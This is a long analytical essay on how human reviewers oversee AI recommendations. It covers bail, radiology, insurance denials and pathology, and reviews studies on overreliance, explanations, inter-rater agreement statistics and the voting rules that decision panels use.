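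In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had participants play a lender who received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default, and let them choose whether to see the explanations. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most money. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Apparently some people prefer not to learn something that would oblige them to give up money. A reviewer with a financial interest in the outcome may leave the link to the record unopened for the same reason.

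### A court that often disagreed

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial on real decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released or may go free on a signature. The Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool, uses the person's age and nine factors about criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the assessment.

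They calculated the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The judge's decisions in those unseen cases provide a baseline, as the unaided evaluators' decisions did at MIT Solve.

| Decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both for a signature | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
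| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The assessment increased agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the effect is real but modest. The judge still departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of cases, usually to be more lenient. About a quarter of defendants had to pay cash bail with or without the assessment, so it mainly affected who had to pay rather than how many people did.

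To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with a gap in the data. If the judge demands cash from somebody, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released on a signature. Random assignment offers a way round this. Let s be the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature, which should be the same in both groups. The judge makes two kinds of error: demanding cash from people who would have stayed out of trouble, and releasing people who do not. The first share is s minus the share who were released and stayed out of trouble. The error rate is therefore

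s − (released, no trouble) + (released, trouble).

Both terms in brackets are observable, and s cancels out when we subtract one group's error rate from the other's. Suppose 60% of people in one group are released and stay out of trouble, and 15% are released and get into trouble. In the other group, the figures are 62% and 13%. The error rates are then s − 45% and s − 49%, so the second group's error rate is four percentage points lower, whatever s is.

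In the interim data from Dane County, seeing the assessment didn't change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what the error rate would have been if the court had always followed the tool. For missed court dates and violent crime, it would have been higher than the judge's, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who posed no problem. The judge often disagreed with the tool, and deferring to it more would have led to worse decisions.

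The trial also shows that the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how much a recommendation changes decisions. People agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases both at MIT Solve and in Dane County, but the recommendation had reduced disagreements by nearly half at MIT Solve and by less than a fifth in Dane County. This difference may be partly because the judge saw scores and a recommendation without a persuasive text, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

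### Radiologists and good advice

Reviewers can also underuse a model, as Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review participants did, and professionals make similar mistakes. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but information about the case that the AI lacked did.

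The researchers found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based partly on the same evidence.

An invented example shows how these errors interact. A patient has a 10% chance of a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by 4, to 4 to 9, or 31%. The AI's prediction would also multiply the odds by 4 on its own. If the prediction is based on separate evidence, the odds should be multiplied by 4 again, which raises the probability to 64%. If it is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability should stay at 31%. If the radiologist always treats the prediction as separate evidence but multiplies the odds by only 2 instead of 4, she arrives at 47% in both cases. That is too low when the prediction is based on separate evidence and too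 high when it is based on the same shadow.

The same reviewer can therefore rely on a model too little in some cases and too much in others, and the two errors may cancel out in her average reliance. Telling her to trust the model more would improve her decisions in the first kind of case and worsen them in the second. To tell the cases apart, she would need to know what the model had responded to, which its prediction alone doesn't show.

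Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case to a human alone or to the AI alone. The working-paper version adds that cases should rarely go to a human with AI assistance. The Arizona and California laws on denials of care would stop an insurer from leaving those denials to the model alone.

These radiologists received predictions without rationales. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, a researcher describes the same failure to combine evidence well as a consistent pattern, and stresses that this work concerns classification models, not generative AI. People may give too little weight to a number and too much to a well-written argument. The studies at MIT Solve and in radiology fit that idea, but they differ in too many other ways to test it.

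Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions. Some received only an AI prediction, while others received explanations, such as text from a language model. In some situations, the explanations appeared to do more harm than good.

### Explanations that are cheaper to check than the case

Explanations can still be useful if checking one takes less effort than doing the task. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Helena Vasconcelos mentions a reading test in which checking the AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage. People accepted the AI's answer, which didn't surprise her.

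The physician could check the three-sentence rationale in a minute, but this wouldn't expose the error, because every sentence is true. A note that page 31 was unreadable would have been just as quick to check and would have led her to the missing drug. An explanation has to be easy to verify and bear on the point where the model might be wrong.

Explanations can also help a reviewer use her own knowledge. In a second experiment, Chan found that explanations improved decisions when they complemented information that participants held privately. Participants still undervalued the explanations because they failed to think through how these would combine with what they knew. This is almost the opposite of the hiring experiment, where reasoning reduced the benefit of private information. The most likely reason is that participants in the hiring experiment already knew which score the model lacked,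 so three more arguments based on the other two scores gave them little they could use.

An explanation can both help and harm the same decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices online with AI advice, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. People who found the system more transparent abandoned a correct first judgement for a wrong recommendation less often, other things being equal. But they also tended to trust the AI's competence more and to see the AI as more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with abandoning correct judgements more often. An experiment that measured only the overall effect could miss these opposing effects. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so the links between those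 attitudes and people's decisions are only correlations.

### Trust, persuasion and avoidance

Suppose a physician upholds 95% of the refusals that a model recommends. She may have learned that the model is usually right, she may find its rationales persuasive, or she may want to avoid spending twenty minutes on a file or answering for a costly approval. Her record would look the same in each case. Researchers can separate these causes only by changing one condition and measuring how often reviewers then agree with the model.

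| Cause | What should change the rate of agreement |
|---|---|
| Justified trust | The model becomes less accurate, or the reviewer gains better evidence |
| Persuasion | A rationale accompanies the same recommendation, including a wrong one |
| Avoidance | Checking becomes easier, or agreeing no longer protects the reviewer from blame |

The hiring experiment contains evidence of both justified trust and persuasion. Among people who saw no reasoning, agreement with the model fell from 88.7% to 77.3% when they were given a third score that the model lacked, as justified trust would predict. The four extra points of agreement among those who saw reasoning look more like persuasion, since nothing in the reasoning could make up for the missing score. In these figures, having the third score changed agreement more than seeing the reasoning did.

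A rationale that informed people would make them agree with the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. At MIT Solve, evaluators who saw narratives overrode fewer of the wrong recommendations, which suggests that the narratives persuaded them without informing them. The same pattern could arise if evaluators were avoiding work, because a written rationale gives them a ready-made reason to reject, which they may adopt without finding it especially convincing. Okoone reports that the researchers partly link the effect to rejections being easier to justify under uncertainty, since they commit the organisation to nothing.

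Blame is harder to study in an experiment because participants have little to lose. Matschak and colleagues' result on responsibility is suggestive, as is the finding that teachers left harsher marks in place when they saw the AI as responsible for them. Workplaces often give reviewers a stronger incentive to defer. If the physician overrides a correct refusal, she alone is on record as having made the mistake, but if she upholds a wrong one, the file shows that she and the model agreed. Still, professionals will accept some trouble to disagree when they think they have good reason, as did the child maltreatment screeners described earlier, who needed a supervisor's approval to override their tool.

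Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that organisations must spend more to motivate people to oversee a more reliable AI. Suppose a reviewer finds a thorough check worth the effort only if she expects to earn more than $2 from it. The check always finds an error if there is one, and she earns a bonus only when it does. The bonus must then exceed $20 if the model is wrong in 10% of cases, and $200 if it is wrong in 1%. If an insurer buys a better model but keeps the old bonus, checking may no longer be worth the effort for its physicians.

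## How far reviewers agree with each other and with themselves

If the insurer gave the psoriasis file to two physicians, one might read to page 31 and approve the drug, while the other might stop at page 10 and uphold the refusal. The patient's treatment would then depend on which physician reviewed the file.

Reviewers can be inconsistent in three ways. Two reviewers may decide the same case differently, one reviewer may decide the same case differently on two occasions, and one reviewer may be harsher than colleagues across all cases. An organisation can detect differences in severity by assigning cases at random and comparing override rates. Detecting the other two kinds of inconsistency requires two judgments of the same case.

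Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can be. If a case has one right answer, two reviewers who disagree can't both be right, so their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. But agreement doesn't show that reviewers are accurate. Two physicians who always stop reading at page 10 will agree on this refusal and both be wrong.

### Two corrections for chance

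Raw agreement is high whenever both reviewers give one verdict much more often than the other. If two physicians review the same 200 recommended refusals and each upholds 90% of them, they would be expected to agree on 164 cases (82%) even if their verdicts were unrelated.

| | Second physician upholds | Second physician overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician upholds | 165 | 15 | 180 |
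| First physician overrides | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | **180** | **20** | **200** |

They agree on 170 cases, or 85%. But if each had picked her 20 overrides blindly, they would both have upheld 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the refusals and both overridden 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would have agreed on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

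κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* gives this estimate as the sum of each verdict's average share times one minus that share, divided by the number of possible verdicts minus one. Here the estimate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.85 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.82.

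The same 200 pairs of decisions therefore score 0.17 on Cohen's kappa and 0.82 on Gwet's AC1. If the physicians had upheld half of the refusals and still agreed on 85%, both measures would have been 0.70. The scores diverge because the two estimates of chance agreement move in opposite directions as one verdict becomes more common. Cohen's estimate rises towards 100%, since two people who nearly always uphold will nearly always agree, whether or not they read the file. Gwet's falls towards zero, because he assumes that reviewers guess only on hard cases and treats lopsided verdicts as a sign that most cases were easy. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports his objection to kappa, that chance agreement should never exceed 50%.

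Kappa can be low even when reviewers are accurate. Suppose two reviewers each have a detection rate of 90% and a false override rate of 5%, and make their errors independently. If the model is wrong half the time, they agree on 86% of cases and kappa is 0.72. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, they agree on 90% of cases but kappa is only 0.41, although their error rates are the same. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that this combination of high agreement and low kappa tends to appear once one verdict accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and most review queues are probably well above that level.

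AC1 has the opposite fault. Two reviewers who each override a random 10% of cases without opening a file would score 0.78, only slightly below the two physicians in the table. AC1 is also easy to misread. On Landis and Koch's popular scale, a kappa above 0.8 is "almost perfect", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale's labels to AC1.

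An organisation would learn more from the table itself. The two physicians agreed on only five of the 20 refusals that at least one of them overrode. Review helps patients only when a physician overrides a refusal, so this 25% agreement matters more to them than the 85%.

### Six clinicians and 500 readings

In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) measured all three kinds of inconsistency among clinicians who monitor chronically ill patients at home. Three physicians and three nurse practitioners graded 500 readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight, with three of the six grading each one. The grades were emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) and not an issue. The clinicians saw trend charts, diagnoses and notes, but not each other's grades or those of the AI agent the study was testing.

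Any two of the three clinicians agreed on a reading's grade 59.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.2% to 69.1% depending on the pair. All three agreed on 42.8% of readings. If every reading has one right grade, the clinicians were wrong at least a fifth of the time on average.

The six clinicians also disagreed with themselves. Each regraded 20 readings, and their grades matched in 75.8% of cases on average, from 55% for one physician to 95% for one nurse practitioner. The paper reports that the readings were repeated five times but does not make clear how many identical grades counted as a match. If two were enough, clinicians with identical grading habits would still agree with each other only about 76% of the time, as often as each agreed with their own grades. Inconsistency within each clinician may therefore account for about 24 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement between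 them, though this is a rough estimate because each person repeated only 20 readings.

Severity grades varied more. One clinician graded 2 of 250 readings (0.8%) as emergencies and another graded 40 of 250 (16.0%). The clinicians graded different but overlapping sets of readings, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twentyfold difference. A single scale from lenient to harsh doesn't describe these clinicians well either. One nurse practitioner recognised only one of the eight emergencies on which two colleagues agreed, but flagged 20 of the 21 readings that they agreed needed action within a day. The nurse practitioner apparently saw the danger but used the word "emergency" differently.

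AnsibleHealth, which developed and uses the AI agent, paid for the study. Its founder and chief executive is an author, and so are all six clinicians. The company benefits if clinicians look inconsistent, because its agent's departures from their grades then seem normal, and the paper reports that clinicians agreed with the agent slightly more often (62.1%) than with each other. The clinicians' median times ranged from 7 to 28 seconds a reading, so a physician who spends twenty minutes on a file might be more consistent. The clinicians never saw the agent's grades, so the figures describe clinical judgement without AI, not review of an AI's output.

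### Scientists who judged criticisms of papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' own reviewers had written some of the criticisms and three AI models the rest. A second scientist independently assessed 908 of the criticisms. None of the scientists received training or took part in a calibration session, in which assessors discuss sample cases to align their standards.

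| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the human's criticism correct? | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Is the AI's criticism correct? | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Is the criticism significant? (three options, human and AI combined) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |

The top row closely resembles the example of the two physicians, because the scientists judged about 90% of the human criticisms correct. The paper attributes the low kappas to the paradox and prefers AC1. But the paradox can't explain why kappa was so much higher for AI criticisms, which the scientists also judged mostly correct. If the two scientists in each pair rejected criticisms equally often, the published figures imply that when one rejected a human criticism, the other also rejected it only about a fifth of the time, compared with slightly more than half the time for AI criticisms. This difference barely shows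 in raw agreement or AC1.

The wording of the question may partly explain the disagreement. It asked whether the main point was "correct and clearly stated", so two scientists could agree on the facts but answer differently because they disagreed about clarity. The instructions also told them to answer no if they had any slight doubt. The AI criticisms all followed a fixed structure with quotations as evidence, whereas the human reviewers wrote freely, which probably made their criticisms more open to such differences.

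The bottom row is not clear evidence that experts disagree more about values than about facts. Raw agreement and AC1 were lower for significance than for correctness, but the significance question had three options, which gave reviewers more ways to disagree. Kappa was no lower for significance (0.31) than for the correctness of all criticisms together (0.28).

Experts disagreed about such decisions before AI was involved. The same paper describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, whose organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the figure would have been 75%, so the committees agreed more often than chance, but many acceptances still depended on which committee reviewed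 the paper. Decisions by an insurer or a welfare office could be more or less consistent than this, because these bodies apply a rule to one person's file, whereas a conference has to choose among many good papers.

### The same idea three weeks later

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) tested how consistently researchers rated the same idea over a longer period. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated seven research ideas from 0 to 10, then rated another set of seven a median of 23 days later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh, a human-written idea based on a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same in both sets, and participants did not know it would return.

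The two ratings of this idea had an intraclass correlation of 0.586 (plausible range 0.35 to 0.76), where 1 would mean identical ratings and 0 no consistency. The researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise.

Individual ratings scattered in both directions around fairly stable standards, so "drift" is a slightly misleading name. Average ratings rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the researchers detected no change in the weight that participants gave to originality, feasibility and other criteria. If all reviewers become harsher over the year, a manager can see it in their override rates, but scatter can change the outcome for individual patients without changing those rates.

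Even a small shift in reviewers' standards can distort the evaluation of a model. Zhang and colleagues used the first ratings to adjust how their system selected ideas, and the selected ideas then scored 0.29 points higher. But the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points over the same period, so there was no sign that the adjustment had helped. Similarly, if physicians override an insurer's model less often after an update, the model may have improved or the physicians may have become more lenient.

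Each participant saw one idea twice, and some may have remembered it, which would make them look more consistent than they were. They were also rating early research ideas, and there is no rule for judging those.

### Agreement that comes from the model

According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), agreement is evidence that a decision is right only if each person does better than chance and their errors are not strongly correlated. When reviewers see the same AI output, their errors can become strongly correlated without anybody noticing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, describes AI assistance as a new form of social influence because many people privately consult the same authoritative source. Two physicians who have never spoken may seem independent even though both have read the same AI rationale.

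Suppose two reviewers are each right in 80% of cases and make their errors independently. They agree in 68% of cases, since both are right in 64% and both are wrong in 4%. Now suppose both see the output of a model that is also right in 80% of cases, with errors independent of theirs, and each adopts it in 80% of cases, whether or not it is right. Each reviewer is still right in 80% of cases, but they now agree in 88%. If the two possible verdicts are equally common, kappa rises from 0.36 to 0.77.

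With the model, disagreement between reviewers alerts the organisation to a smaller share of errors. The second reviewer contradicts 29% of the first one's errors, whereas she would have contradicted 80% without the model.

Experiments have found similar increases in kappa, but accuracy rose as well. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance made pathologists' diagnoses more accurate and raised their agreement from 0.55 to 0.76 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters.

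In *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026), reviewers who were not dermatologists but had been trained by one read cancer patients' notes to identify who had developed skin reactions to immunotherapy. The study treated a specialist's reading as the correct answer. One pair of reviewers worked unaided, while the other saw a recommendation from a system built on GPT-4o, with supporting excerpts.

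| | Unaided pair | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Patients with a reaction correctly identified | 79% | 91% |
| Patients without a reaction correctly identified | 87% | 92% |

If these rates are averages for the two members of each pair, the unaided reviewers were wrong about 16% of patients and the assisted reviewers about 8%. Both members of a pair misjudged about 4% of patients without AI and 5% with it, so the improvement came almost entirely from fewer patients being misjudged by only one member. Each assisted reviewer shared more than half of her errors with her colleague, compared with a quarter for the unaided reviewers. The model may have led both assisted reviewers to the same mistakes, or the patients they still misjudged may have been the hardest. Some of the difference may also come from the reviewers themselves, since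 there was only one pair in each condition and no mention of random assignment.

In *iSight* (2026), pathologists judged stained tissue first alone and then with a model's prediction. Their average kappa rose from 0.63 to 0.70, and differences between people can't explain the rise because the same pathologists judged both times. In a second collection of images it rose from 0.74 to 0.76, but those images had no established right answers, so nobody can tell whether the pathologists became more accurate or only agreed more with the model. Most organisations can't tell either, because they lack established right answers for their own cases.

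None of these experiments shows reviewers agreeing more with each other without becoming more accurate. The MIT Solve experiment comes closer, but it shows more agreement with the model rather than among evaluators. Those who read the model's narratives followed its recommendations more often without making better decisions.

In *From Days to Minutes*, two physicians regraded the 17 readings that the AI agent had rated at least two levels more serious than most of the clinicians had. Working separately, one physician sided with the original majority on two readings and the other on one. After discussing the cases, they sided with the majority on none. Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent had noticed what the clinicians missed. That may be true, but the agent's reasoning may also have influenced the physicians. Both had read it in full before grading, and no comparison group graded the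 same readings without it.

### What a disagreement calls for

When two reviewers reach different verdicts, one of them may have made a mistake. The physician who stopped at page 10 would presumably change her mind if her colleague showed her the letter. Disagreements of this kind end when both reviewers have the same evidence, so the remedy is better access to records, more time or training.

Other disagreements remain after reviewers have shared all their evidence, because the rule is unclear. Suppose the patient took the second drug for only two weeks and stopped because of nausea. Both physicians have read the letter, but one counts this as a drug that "failed" and the other does not. Someone with authority over the coverage rule has to decide what "failed" means, and the insurer should then apply that definition to earlier refusals as well.

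The categories on a review form can also make reviewers seem to disagree more than they do. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two people checked an agent's findings and could accept, edit or reject each one. Their agreement was only fair to moderate, partly because one would accept a finding that the other lightly edited, which is barely a disagreement about the finding. But on research grants, one reviewer often edited a finding that the other rejected, and that does change the result.

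It can be hard to tell from counts alone whether a reviewer missed an error or applied a different standard. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists corrected original and AI-written reports. Of all the sentence errors and omissions they marked, over 80% were marked by only one of the three reviewers. The researchers were not surprised, because reporting styles vary so much. The other two reviewers may have overlooked a mistake or considered the sentence acceptable. Judgments also differed among the students who compared layouts of the same reasoning, who rarely agreed on which step mattered most. Showing the other two radiologists the marked sentence and asking whether it needs correcting would separate the two explanations.

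Some disagreements remain even when the evidence is complete and everyone reads the rule the same way, because the rule leaves a choice open. In the remote-monitoring study, clinicians were supposed to choose "emergency" for a borderline reading if an immediate risk was uncertain but possible. They still had to decide how small a possibility should count, which depends on how they weigh a needless phone call against a missed heart attack. An insurer's physicians face a similar choice when they decide whether care is "medically necessary".

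Training can make reviewers agree on cases where either verdict is defensible, but this sets policy without disclosing it. A patient also has a legitimate complaint if her treatment depends on which physician she gets, even when both verdicts are defensible. Whoever is responsible for the policy should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors and publish the decision. Until then, nobody can calculate a detection rate for these cases, because nobody has established which verdicts are wrong.

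## What a panel adds to a single reviewer

If two physicians disagree about the psoriasis refusal, the insurer still has to give the patient one answer. The panel's rule for settling disagreements can change how many errors the panel makes, and which kinds, even if each member judges exactly as she would alone.

### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast-screening programmes in the UK and many other European countries have two people read each woman's X-rays:

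1. One reader examines the images and records whether the woman should come back for more tests.
2. Another reader does the same, ideally without seeing the earlier verdict.
3. If the two verdicts match, the decision stands.
4. If they differ, a third reader or a small group examines the images and decides. Screeners call this arbitration.

An insurer could copy this by having two physicians separately review each refusal its model recommends and sending only the disputed ones to a third. But if the first two agree because they made the same mistake, such as not opening page 31, the third never sees the file.

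### A team that decides together

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how a Colorado county decides which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A hotline worker writes down what the caller says, and most reports go to a team that meets the next weekday morning, made up of about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. Someone reads the caller's account aloud. Members check the family's history with the agency, criminal records and other sources, while a colleague takes notes in a shared document. The supervisor usually also checks a computer-generated risk score. The team then talks until everyone agrees on whether to send an investigator. It sends one for about 30% of reports.

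Unlike the two screening readers, these social workers form their views while listening to one another, so they can correct a colleague's mistake immediately, but they can also adopt it.

### A panel that hears appeals

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, where software makes many of the moderation decisions. Users can go to the Board only after appealing to Meta and losing, and the Board takes up a tiny share of the cases it receives. A small panel of members considers the post, the user's statement, Meta's reasons and public comments, then drafts a decision. If the full Board votes to approve the draft, Meta must apply the ruling to that post.

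The Board has overturned Meta's original decision in most of the cases it has published, but this is weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 500 of them wrongly, and users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 3% of the justified ones. A panel would then receive 150 appeals against wrongful removals and 285 against justified ones. If it judged every appeal correctly, it would reverse 34% of the removals it reviewed, although only 5% of all the software's removals were wrong.

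The Board's own reversal rate differs even more from Meta's error rate, because the Board picks difficult or important cases and Meta sometimes concedes a mistake once a case is picked. An insurer that reports how often its appeal panel sides with patients should expect the same distortion.

### How the voting rule changes the errors

The physician in the earlier calculation corrected 40% of the model's wrong refusals and overrode 5% of the right ones. With the model wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, that left 105 errors. Suppose three physicians with these rates review every case and err independently of one another.

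If overriding takes a majority, the panel corrects an error when two or three of its members catch it. The probability is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2%.

The same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.4 gives a false override rate of 0.7%. If any one member can override, the panel misses an error only when all three members miss it, so it corrects 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4% of errors. But it also overrides 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of correct refusals.

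| Who must agree to override | Wrong refusals corrected | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 40.0% | 60.0 | 45.0 | 105.0 |
| Two of three | 35.2% | 64.8 | 6.5 | 71.3 |
| Any one of three | 78.4% | 21.6 | 128.4 | 150.0 |
| All three | 6.4% | 93.6 | 0.1 | 93.7 |

Majority voting leaves the fewest errors because it reduces false overrides, which two physicians seldom make on the same case. It catches fewer of the model's mistakes than one physician does, since each member is more likely to miss a mistake than to notice it. Enlarging the panel soon stops helping. Five members would leave about 69 errors, but seven would bring the total back to 71, because there are almost no false overrides left to remove and larger panels miss more of the model's mistakes. If each physician caught 70% of the model's mistakes, a majority of three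 would catch 78%, and voting would reduce both missed mistakes and false overrides.

Arbitration gives the same results as majority voting with fewer reviews, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two readers agree. This holds as long as the arbitrator judges as independently as the others. These physicians would disagree in about 134 of the 1,000 cases, so the insurer would pay for roughly 2,134 reviews instead of 3,000.

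The best rule also depends on which error does more harm. Suppose a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as a wrongful approval. Total harm, measured in wrongful approvals, is then 345 with one reviewer, 331 with a majority vote and 236 when any one member can override. Letting any one member override does less harm than majority voting once a wrongful refusal is more than about 2.8 times as bad. The EU's AI Act in effect applies the override rule to remote biometric identification, because two people must confirm a match and either can block it.

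### When all three read the same account

Physicians at one insurer are unlikely to err independently, because they all read the same recommendation and rationale. Suppose that in half of the cases this shared material leads all three to the same verdict, so the panel has the same detection and false override rates as a single reviewer. Suppose also that they judge independently in the other half.

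| Rule | Independent in every case | Alike in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 71 | 88 |
| Any one of three | 150 | 127 |

Both totals move halfway towards the 105 errors of a single reviewer, so majority voting loses half of its advantage. The any-one rule produces fewer errors than before, because there are fewer separate chances of a false override, but its detection rate drops from 78.4% to 59.2%. An insurer that chose this rule to protect patients would get less protection than it had calculated.

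### Pathologists who never met

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*, tested voting with 32 pathologists, trainees and medical students from ten US medical centres. The participants marked dividing cells, which help doctors grade a tumour, in 48 images of brain tumours. They worked first unaided and then, three months later, with an AI model's suggestions on screen.

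Gu and colleagues simulated the panels from participants' data. They drew three participants at random, kept every mark that at least two of them had made, and repeated the draw 100 times. They did the same for larger groups. The participants didn't discuss the images or know how anyone else had voted.

| | One doctor with AI | Vote of three doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.779 | 0.852 | n/a |
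| Relative self-reliance | 0.735 | 0.964 | n/a |
| Share of marks that were correct | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.961 |
| Share of dividing cells found | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.841 |

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that participants kept after the AI gave wrong advice, so voting seems to have almost eliminated overreliance. The researchers attribute this to the AI's false alarms persuading some participants but rarely more than half of them, which meant a majority vote could remove the resulting mistakes.

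However, the jump to 0.964 is larger than voting alone should produce. If three people each independently keep a right answer 73.5% of the time, a majority of them keeps it about 83% of the time. The panel and single-doctor figures probably cover different cases. The panel figure counts only cases in which the unaided vote was right, so at least two of the three doctors had been right without help. Those cases are likely to be easier than the ones in which a single doctor was right.

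The effect on accuracy was weaker. Panels of three were not significantly better than one doctor in either the share of their marks that were correct or the share of cells they found. Panels of five or more had a significantly higher share of correct marks, but the 100 draws reuse the same 29 people, so the statistical tests overstate the certainty of the results. The AI alone found as many cells as the panel of three and made fewer false marks.

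These doctors could also check each suggestion at a glance, because all the evidence was in the image. On average, they opened only 14.5% of the AI's explanations, and 14 of the 29 never opened one. The insurer's physicians, by contrast, have a rationale in front of them and the evidence forty pages deep, so their mistakes may vary much less from one physician to the next.

### What discussion can gain or lose

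If panel members vote without talking first, what only one of them knows can't change the others' votes. Suppose only one of three physicians reads the letter on page 31. She votes to override the refusal, her colleagues vote to uphold it, and the majority confirms a wrong decision. If they talk first, she can show them the letter and all three will approve the drug.

In the best case, one physician who finds an error can always convince the others, so by the earlier figures the panel corrects 78.4% of the model's mistakes. If her colleagues also talk her out of a mistaken override unless one of them has made the same mistake, the panel makes only the 6.5 false overrides that a majority would make, and the total falls to 28 errors. In the worst case, everyone adopts the opinion of whoever speaks first. The panel then makes 105 errors, the same number as one physician, and costs three times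 as much in pay.

Discussion should work best when a member can prove her point, for example with a letter showing that the patient took the second drug. Nobody can produce a document that proves whether a defendant will commit another crime, so a group discussing that question has less protection against conformity.

### Groups that predicted reoffending

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, gave online workers this harder kind of question. Participants saw eight facts about a real defendant, such as age, race and earlier offences, and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that US courts have used. They then predicted whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three people worked alone, and 92 groups discussed each case in a chat room until everyone chose the same answer.

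| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Followed the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Overrode a wrong prediction | 47% | 32% |
| Overrode a right prediction | 37% | 24% |

The 2.5-point difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could easily be due to chance. Groups overrode the AI less often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The formula used earlier for readers of flawed reasoning gives a d′ of about 0.25 for both groups and individuals, so discussion made people more willing to accept the AI's prediction but no better at telling when it was wrong.

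Voting alone would not fully explain this. If three people with the individuals' rates had voted independently, they would have overridden 45% of the wrong predictions and 31% of the right ones, and the groups that talked overrode fewer of both. The comparison is rough, partly because 43 of the 92 groups had only two members. From the chat logs, the AI seems to have gained influence through how groups used its prediction. Some opened with it and spent the discussion deciding whether to accept it. Others used it as a tiebreaker, as when one participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

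The groups' greater deference did little damage here because the tool was right slightly more often than not, on 56.7% of the profiles the researchers used. For every extra error the groups accepted, they also accepted at least one extra right answer. With a more accurate model, deferring more would have reduced total errors but still left more of the model's mistakes uncorrected.

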